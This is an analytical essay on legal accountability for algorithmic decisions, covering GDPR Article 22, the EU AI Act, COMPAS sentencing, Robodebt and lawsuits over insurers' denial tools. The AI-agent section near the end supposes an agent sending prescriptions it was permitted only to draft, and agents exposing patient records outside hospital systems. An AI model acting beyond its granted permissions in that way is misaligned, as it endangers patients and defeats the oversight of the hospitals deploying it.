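Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still put her side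 of the case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

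The court rejected this defence. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and according to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, and it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The court also saw that the opposite ruling would leave OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

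After this ruling, a company may not be able to defend itself by saying it only provides scores, even if that is true. Whether it is making decisions depends on what its customers do with the scores. If two companies sold identical scores, Article 22 might apply only to the one whose customers nearly always follow them.

It can be hard to prove how strongly a customer draws on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. In a disputed case, refusal rates alone would not be enough proof. If a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be deferring to the score, or they may have examined every application and agreed with the score 98 times. A court would also need to know how long they spent on each application and what else they looked at. Similarly, under 2018 guidance from European data protection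 regulators, a decision is still solely automated if the person who makes it routinely applies an automated profile without any real influence on the result.

Article 22 only partly fits the hip case. Leaving a man with a broken hip untreated certainly affects him significantly, and if the ward does nothing after a low score, the score determines whether he is treated. But the carer supplies much of that score by filling in checklists, so the assessment is not solely automated. The home, rather than the app's maker, may also have to comply, because the maker may only process residents' data on the home's behalf, whereas SCHUFA calculates scores for its own business. The article would clearly apply if an app scanned faces by itself and set the dose of painkillers. Since a pain score is health data, the home would then need the resident's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial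 public interest, and a man with advanced dementia cannot consent.

### The right to an explanation, and plans to change Article 22

People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's credit too poor. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. It may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one missed payment instead of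 three.

A company that invokes trade secrets must now show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. SCHUFA could therefore no longer refuse OQ's request just by citing secrecy. But an explanation may reveal only some kinds of error. A customer who learns that three missed payments lowered her score can check whether she missed them, though she still can't tell whether missed payments should count so heavily.

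In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise draft then circulated among the member states, and according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it appeared to drop the change to the article's structure.

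The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Two weeks earlier, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political camps were still far apart on the package. Until the two sides agree, the original Article 22 applies. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

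### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead lets organisations use tools for important decisions but requires human oversight of the tools it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage. Annex I covers products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the tool, and the deployer, which uses it.

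Under Article 14, the provider must design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the tool. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If these duties had applied in the hip case, the app's maker would have had to explain when a low score was unreliable, and the home would have had to give the nurse the authority to ignore one. The Act places these duties on the organisations, not on the nurse.

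Article 86 gives people a right to have the deployer explain the tool's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human made a real decision with the tool's help. But it covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A care home might therefore owe an explanation to a job applicant it rejected with the help of AI, but not to a resident whose pain its app missed.

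In July 2026, the EU postponed many of these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance harder than expected. The dates below come from the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
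| Design the tool so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Assign competent overseers with authority (Article 26) | Deployer | The same dates |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 on the Act's wording, for Annex III uses only |

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the amendment excluded only AI in machinery from the high-risk rules, so makers of medical devices still have to comply by August 2028.

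The date Article 86 takes effect is open to argument. The EU postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in another chapter, so the right to an explanation seems to have applied since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a tool as high-risk, so an employer could argue that it has no high-risk tool to explain until December 2027.

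The July amendment also weakened a duty that oversight depends on. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently well, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. Those who use tools listed in Annex III will still need trained overseers from December 2027, but until then a hospital or employer can comply by doing much less.

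### How a ranking settles most outcomes

The person with authority to decide may enter a process too late to affect most of its results. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. Applicants answer questions in a chat, and software scores the answers and gives recruiters a ranked list. The researchers interviewed staff, mapped who would know what at each stage, and compared three ways of using the tool. For each, they asked whether the hiring manager could take responsibility for the decision, given how the organisation had reached it.

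| Use of the tool | Who assesses the applicants | Can the manager take responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| It removes applicants who lack a mandatory requirement | Staff assess everyone else | Yes |
| It ranks the applicants before a selection meeting | Staff, starting from the ranking | Only partly |
| It ranks the applicants and only those at the top proceed | Staff see only the top group | At best partly for the top group, not at all for the others |

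Suppose 200 people apply, the software passes on the top ten, and the manager hires one of them. The manager makes a real choice among those ten, but the software alone rejected the other 190. Under the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling, each of those 190 people was subject to a solely automated decision, so the employer would need one of Article 22's exceptions.

At a selection meeting, staff could in principle select anyone on the list, even a low-ranked applicant. But with the tool, they would arrive with only the ranking, whereas under the municipality's existing process recruiters and managers scored the applicants themselves before meeting and so had already formed opinions. A companion paper on the same case, *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026), adds that recruiters could open every answer but could not edit the scores. To disagree with the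 ranking, they had to read through the answers and work around the software, while accepting it took no effort.

The vendor declared that its tool was only meant to support recruiters. Brännström and colleagues argue that this declaration promotes human oversight but also defers responsibility, and that it cannot fully absolve the vendor if people base their decisions on what the tool provides. They suggest that vendors should accept responsibility for specific parts of the decision. For example, the vendor could answer for the accuracy of the scores, and the municipality for the cut-off.

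The two papers model what would happen under each arrangement but don't measure how often recruiters overrule a ranking. One of the researchers co-owns the auditing firm involved in the municipality's assessment, though the firm was paid for the assessment and not for the research.

The case doesn't show that more human involvement is always better. Before the tool, staff discussed applicants in informal meetings and kept few notes, so the personnel manager could not reconstruct how they had reached a decision. The tool's records let her do so in part. The tool also relied on outside contractors to score the interviews of a minority of applicants, and recruiters could not see which applicants these were. The vendor's tests had found no bias by gender or ethnicity in its most-used scoring models, which treat each answer separately. The contractors, however, read whole interviews, which gave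 them more clues about who the applicant was. After the assessment, the vendor had to disclose which applicants the contractors had scored.

### Risk scores in sentencing

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but courts and legislatures have limited delegation in particular fields. The leading case on sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

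Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process because he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, the scores described groups of offenders instead of him, and the program took his gender into account. The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own.

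The court also required sentencing reports with COMPAS scores to include written warnings. Judges must be told, for example, that the method is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies suggest the program rates minority offenders as riskier than they are. These warnings resemble the general accuracy figures that doctors saw in the traffic-light experiment, but they come without any rating for the individual case. A judge who reads that the program may be unfair to minorities still does not know how much to discount the score in front of her.

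The rule that a score must not be determinative is difficult to enforce, because the main evidence is the judge's own account. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but few people can reliably tell what they would have done without information they already had. A judge who gives reasons independent of the score may still have been influenced by it. If a defendant's record and the seriousness of his crime would justify anything from four to seven years, a high score could move the judge from four years to six, and the same reasons would support both sentences.

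The test in the SCHUFA ruling is better because it depends on how lenders generally respond to scores. A court that applied this test to sentencing would compare the sentences of similar offenders with different scores. It might find that the scores change sentences substantially even though every judge gave independent reasons.

### Denials that only a clinician may make

Health insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Any software used in the review must also take the patient's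 own circumstances into account and may not rely solely on group data. Other states have passed similar laws. Arizona, for example, requires a medical director to review each such denial and exercise independent medical judgement.

The California law lets software alone approve a treatment, but not deny one. This makes sense because a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without needed care. A care home could apply the same principle to pain scores. A high score could automatically trigger a call to a nurse, but a low score would never be enough to withhold help from a resident who had just fallen.

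How well the law protects patients depends on how carefully the clinician reviews each denial. If an insurer gives a doctor 300 proposed denials to sign in a six-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each, which is too little to consider a patient's history. Signing without considering it would break the law, but her signature doesn't show whether she did. Patients who have sued insurers over automated denials have had to find out what happened before the doctor signed.

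### When an official must use her own judgement

Under a long-standing rule of public law, an official who is given discretion by statute may not hand it to someone else without legal authority. In the English case *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse such applications if the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because, although the housing minister had signed it, his policy had in effect given the decision to his colleague. An official who always refuses an application when software rates it as high-risk is in a similar position.

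The rule lets officials follow a general policy instead of considering every case from scratch. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a ministry to refuse grants for any item that cost less than £25, as long as it was willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. A department can therefore use a score as its normal guide, but it risks breaking the rule if staff cannot depart from the score when someone shows that it does not fit their case.

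Legislatures can also authorise automated decisions. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats them as the department head's own. Without such a law, a court may find that no decision was made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the tax office then demanded the interest. A majority of the court sided with the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to cancel it. The requirement for that process is meant to protect citizens from unthinking officials, but in this case it allowed the tax office to go back on its letter.

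### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a law permitting automation does not make the results lawful. Between 2015 and 2019, the benefits agency used the scheme to look for overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported to the agency with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the agency asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software divided the annual income by 26 and assumed that the recipient had earned that average every fortnight.

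In a hypothetical case, a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and lives on benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. The software spreads her earnings evenly over the whole year, which assigns A$1,000 to each of those fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, it calculates a debt of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in total, although she owes nothing. The method gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

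Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful because entitlement to benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of that. The scheme also left people to disprove debts that the government should have had to prove. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

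In 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It blamed ministers and senior officials rather than the software. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the averaging might be unlawful, and an early briefing had said that the scheme would need new legislation. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, allowed his colleagues to be misled because he did not ask why the briefing's warning had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding. The Commission also criticised later ministers and other officials, including Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for the scheme and did nothing of substance when she learned of signs that it was illegal.

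Robodebt left no responsibility gap, because the averaging rule was simple enough for anyone to understand, and identifiable people chose it, defended it and ignored warnings about it. The scheme is also weak evidence that a human should have made each decision, because an officer who divided the annual income by 26 with a calculator would have produced the same unlawful debt. Some staff did see the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in 2017 to explain the error, but she had no authority to stop the scheme, and it continued for more than two years.

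### Does a human in the loop make a difference?

All these rules, except those that only require an explanation, are based on the assumption that a human will improve the decision or at least make it fairer. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some of these policies prohibit solely automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to override the tool, and some require that human involvement be meaningful.

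Green argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice and often override its good advice. The policies therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security. A government can adopt a flawed tool by promising that an official will check it, then blame that official when the tool goes wrong. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and to let the public review this justification before they adopt the tool.

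The evidence on advice supports the first criticism only in part. Inexperienced radiologists usually went wrong when the tool did, but the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study mostly kept their own right answers, and wrong predictions seldom misled the lung pathologists. People can catch a tool's errors if they have the relevant skill and some evidence of their own. An employer can measure whether they do so in a particular workplace. For example, a care home could include 20 wrong scores in a training exercise and count how many its nurses question. If they question only three, the home should not tell families that a nurse checks every reading.

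Green's second criticism is stronger because it doesn't depend on people always failing. Under Article 22, an organisation can avoid a prohibition by involving a human, so it has a reason to do so as cheaply as possible. Brännström and colleagues add that the person who uses the tool is often not the person accountable for the decision. An organisation may give a recruiter all the relevant information but no mandate to act on it, leaving her formally responsible but unable to exercise that responsibility.

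Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists other roles for the human, such as justifying the decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, and being accountable for it. On this view, a benefits officer who agrees with the software every time may still be worth having. She can hear what a claimant has to say and change the decision if he produces his payslips. She can also explain the decision, and she can have a duty to do so, which software cannot have even if it generates an explanation.

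This reply justifies giving people someone to appeal to, but not having a human glance at every decision in advance. If an agency makes 1,000 decisions a week, checking each one for two minutes takes about 33 hours, which is enough time for officials to spend an hour on each of 33 appeals. Officials are far more likely to find a mistake in an hour with the claimant and his documents than in two minutes with a score.

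An appeal also requires a record of how the decision was made. In the hiring case, someone reviewing a rejected applicant's complaint could see the questions, answers and scores. But if good answers had received low scores, the reviewer could not find out why, or whether software or a contractor had scored them, so nobody could answer the complaint.

Even successful appeals may not correct the system. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals in Australia, ruled in several cases that Robodebt's averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his rulings, but it kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them. Appeals protect people who don't appeal only if the agency must check other cases for the same error.

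Some people do not or cannot appeal. Many Robodebt recipients paid because they assumed the government was right, and the man with the broken hip could not say that he was in pain. For people like him, a human has to examine the person rather than the score before the decision is made.

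## How do organisations move responsibility through the tools they adopt?

Even where the law requires a human clinician to examine the patient, the employer decides how much time the clinician has, which tool she uses and what happens to her if she disagrees with it. An organisation can formally allow staff to reject a tool's assessment but make doing so so difficult or risky that few do. If a patient then comes to harm, the organisation can truthfully say that a person made the decision.

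### A target of one per cent

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. They cover post-acute care, such as a nursing home stay after an operation. A company called naviHealth manages this care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. The naviHealth program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in care by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of 6 million earlier patients.

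Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT investigated naviHealth in a 2023 series, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. According to internal documents they obtained, naviHealth expected its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the program predicted in 2022, and narrowed the target to less than 1% in 2023.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. Suppose the program predicts a total of 100 days for ten patients, and the case manager meets the target if the patients stay no more than 101 days in total. If one patient needs 16 extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the other nine have to leave a total of 15 days early for the case manager to meet the target. Short stays also count, so a patient who gets worse and goes back to hospital after three days makes the target easier to meet.

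Case managers were allowed to ask for more days, but former staff told Ross and Herman that the company's doctors refused most requests and that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Their managers asked those who repeatedly departed from the prediction whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Another case manager usually had 27 patients and one week had 40.

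A training document told staff how to respond when a nurse thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave. They were to say that the prediction came from similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" But patients differ from the average, and the sickest need the most extra time. The prediction is also based on past lengths of stay, which don't simply show how long recovery took. The physician Ziad Obermeyer told STAT that people leave nursing homes partly because they run out of money or have family at home.

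UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither uses the program to deny care nor rewards staff for doing so. Its spokesperson said the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The last point is a weak defence, since a case manager can change her average only by changing how long individual patients stay.

The documents are strong evidence that the targets existed. The evidence about the targets' effect is weaker, because it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous, and cannot show how many patients left too early. Several of those employees thought the program was useful for understanding what a patient would need, but objected to managers turning its estimate into a deadline.

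### A review that takes a second

Cigna, another large American insurer, has a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for the test or treatment. If it isn't, the system sends the claim to a Cigna doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

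Cigna replied that PxDx only matches codes and does not use AI, and that it does not deny anyone care because it runs after treatment. However, a patient may still have to pay for a test they have already had.

A doctor can add little to the review of some insurance claims. If a clinic bills for a pregnancy test and gives a broken arm as the reason, someone has probably typed the wrong code. If the insurer denies such a claim, whoever wrote the list of acceptable diagnoses made the real decision and should answer for it. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening them takes on formal responsibility for a judgement she did not make. California's SB 1120 now forbids this practice when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary.

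### What the courts have decided

Patients sued both companies in 2023. Neither case has reached trial, and the main question in each is still open.

| | UnitedHealth: nH Predict | Cigna: PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| Patients allege | The program replaced doctors in deciding coverage | An algorithm rejected claims that nobody examined individually |
| Company admits | The program helps staff set dates for reviewing a patient's stay | Some services go through PxDx |
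| Company denies | That doctors rely on the program to deny care | That the lawsuit has any basis |
| Court has decided | Contract claims can proceed, but most others cannot | The case can proceed in part |
| Still undecided | Whether the program in effect decided coverage | Whether the reviews were lawful |

In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the patients who sued UnitedHealth summarise their complaint as improper delegation. Their insurance documents said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about their care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims that UnitedHealth broke this promise and failed to deal with members in good faith. The court will therefore ask who made the decisions rather than whether each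 patient needed more care.

In September 2026, social media posts presented the UnitedHealth lawsuit as breaking news about an AI with a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, pointed out that the story was almost three years old. The figure is also misleading. The patients allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, which UnitedHealth disputes, and The Hospitalist reports that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 200 of 100,000 people appealed and 180 won, this would prove 180 wrong denials but reveal little about the other 99,800. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be far below 90%. But many people who are ill or confused give up on good cases, so there could be far more than 180 wrong denials.

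UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but only naviHealth's roughly 122 doctors can deny it. It adds that the doctors assess each patient individually without relying on nH Predict. By its account, coordinators use the program to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the nursing home, but they make the final choice of date. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, again denied that the program replaced doctors or that the company made staff follow it.

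The date of a review can affect its result. If the program predicts a 17-day stay and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, a doctor may stop payment that day, even if she never looks at the prediction. If the review were on day 25, the patient would have had eight more days to recover. Scheduling the review by the prediction does no harm if the doctor examines the evidence carefully and lets patients stay when they need to, but it matters a great deal if she tends to treat the review date as the discharge date.

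In 2019, naviHealth's program predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer denied further payment, a naviHealth doctor cited that estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified for coverage. Walter's notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Her case shows that a doctor can sign a decision and still rely on the tool. It doesn't disprove what UnitedHealth says about its own reviews, because UnitedHealth was not her insurer and did not yet own naviHealth.

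In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence that could show which of these accounts is right. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents about whether the company designed the program to replace doctors' decisions, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, and how its AI Review Board oversaw the program. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. The code probably matters less here than the pay and disciplinary records, because staff could treat the same program's output as a helpful guide or a binding deadline, depending on how their company pays and disciplines them.

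The order also mentions a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as nH Predict, so we cannot tell from the increase alone which of them caused it.

The patients also want compensation for overpaying. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that their premiums paid for a review process that nH Predict had replaced. In its defence, UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed this defence on 1 September and told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The earlier timetable, which Elkins (2026)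 set in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In March 2025, a federal judge in California narrowed the suit but let it proceed, dismissing the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits while allowing the patients to revise them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that three patients had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients seem to find it hard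 to tell whether a tool played any part in a denial, and if they can't tell, they can hardly hold anyone responsible for it.

A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another patient from the case in August 2026, leaving two. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to apply to represent a wider group. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

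### Overrides that need permission

Hospitals can also make it risky to disagree with a tool. In 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure it was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can affect white blood cell counts in a similar way. Hospital protocol required a blood test. Beebe could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the patient did not have sepsis.

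This account comes from one nurse, who also represented her union at the hospital. The protocol is defensible, since sepsis can kill within hours and a blood test usually does little harm. The penalty is harder to defend, because it gives a nurse a reason to follow the alert even when she is fairly sure it's wrong.

National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, surveyed about 1,000 nurses that year. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were not in patients' best interests. Of these, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. A union's survey may attract nurses with complaints, so a quarter may be too high for nurses in general. But the survey shows that many nurses do not feel they can always override the tool.

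In a randomised trial, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested what happens when an alert is difficult to override. The alert warned against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients on warfarin. Clinicians who got an alert that nearly blocked the order dropped the prescription 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the comparison group. The software contained the same medical knowledge throughout, so most of this difference came from how hard the alert was to override. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

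It should be easier for staff to override a tool to give a patient more attention than to give less. If a care home nurse wants to examine a restless resident despite a low pain score, she should not need permission. If she wants to ignore a high score, asking her to consult a colleague is reasonable, as long as one is available at night.

### Disclaimers and labels

A contract can make one party pay for the mistakes of a tool that another party controls. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims, while a hold-harmless clause protects a party from responsibility for such losses. Koppel and Kreda warned in the journal JAMA in 2009 that vendors of hospital software used these clauses to avoid liability, even for faults that they knew about and their customers did not. The vendors reasoned that a trained clinician should notice when the software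 is wrong.

Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds a hospital 40% responsible and a vendor 60%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it may have to pay the whole amount. If the contract instead caps what the vendor owes the hospital at one year's fees of $50,000, the hospital can recover only a small part of any loss the vendor caused. Such terms don't normally prevent the patient from suing the vendor, but they reduce the vendor's incentive to fix errors. A large hospital group may be able to refuse them, but a single nursing home probably can't.

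Mello and Guha (2024), in the New England Journal of Medicine, advise hospitals to negotiate contracts in which developers indemnify them for errors in the software and carry enough insurance to pay. A fair contract would still leave the hospital liable if it used the tool on the wrong patients or understaffed the ward. The contract should also require the vendor to report known faults, because a hospital can't protect patients from faults it doesn't know about.

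The label "decision support only" has a similar effect without a contract. It is accurate only if staff can dispute the tool's output in practice. naviHealth called its program a "guide" but set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays less than 1% away from its predictions. In such a workplace, the label mainly helps the company argue that someone else decided. If managers know this and use the label to avoid questions, they are practising agency laundering.

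Regulators can discourage organisations from shifting responsibility onto a tool by looking at how they use it. Medicare told insurers that from 2024 they could not rely on their own technology to deny care. Ross and Herman also cite a 1987 ruling, *Fox v. Bowen*, that entitles nursing home patients to an individual assessment of their need for therapy. However, the FDA reviews many tools that doctors use for diagnosis but not those insurers use to decide whether to pay. An insurer's program can therefore affect a patient's care even if no one outside the company has tested it.

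In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy opposing insurers' use of autonomous or semi-autonomous AI systems in place of a doctor's review, according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. The association also calls on insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind a denial, and wants audits every year and whenever the model, its training data or the guidelines change significantly. Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, notes that Texas went further in 2025 by banning insurers from using AI to make a denial "wholly or partly".

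Disclosing the logic would help patients contest a denial. But doctors already issue the denials at UnitedHealth and Cigna, so requiring a doctor's review would change little unless someone also checks how long the review takes and how the company rewards it. The Texas ban could do more if a program that only suggests the review date counts as "partly" making the decision. Neither remedy reaches every patient. The association's policy is not law, and the Minnesota ruling suggests that a state ban might not bind Medicare Advantage plans, because federal standards override most state rules for those plans.

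### Who answers for an AI agent?

An AI agent can assess a patient and also carry out a series of actions, such as checking a record, renewing a prescription and messaging the pharmacy, without a person approving each step. The label "decision support" does not fit such a system, and hospitals and AI developers disagree about who should be responsible for its actions.

Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" in October between health systems and the companies that develop the most advanced models. They disagree about who will control AI agents and who will be responsible for them. Anderson said that in most American states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals also fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems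 and expose patients' records. Anderson's coalition includes both hospitals and technology companies, but the developers may describe the dispute differently.

A hospital and the developer of an agent it uses each control part of what the agent does. The developer determines how the model behaves and can change it with an update, while the hospital determines which records the agent can open and which actions it can take. If an agent permitted only to draft prescriptions sends one anyway, the developer is more responsible, but if the hospital gave it permission to send them and nobody checked the doses, the hospital is. A hospital should not agree to bear all of the liability if it can't see what an update changed or can't switch the agent off.

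Anderson thinks companies may come to accept shared liability, and gives the example of Doctronic's insured prescription renewals. But renewing prescriptions is a narrow task, so the example doesn't show that a developer would accept liability for an agent that works across a whole hospital.

### Keeping responsibility with those who have control

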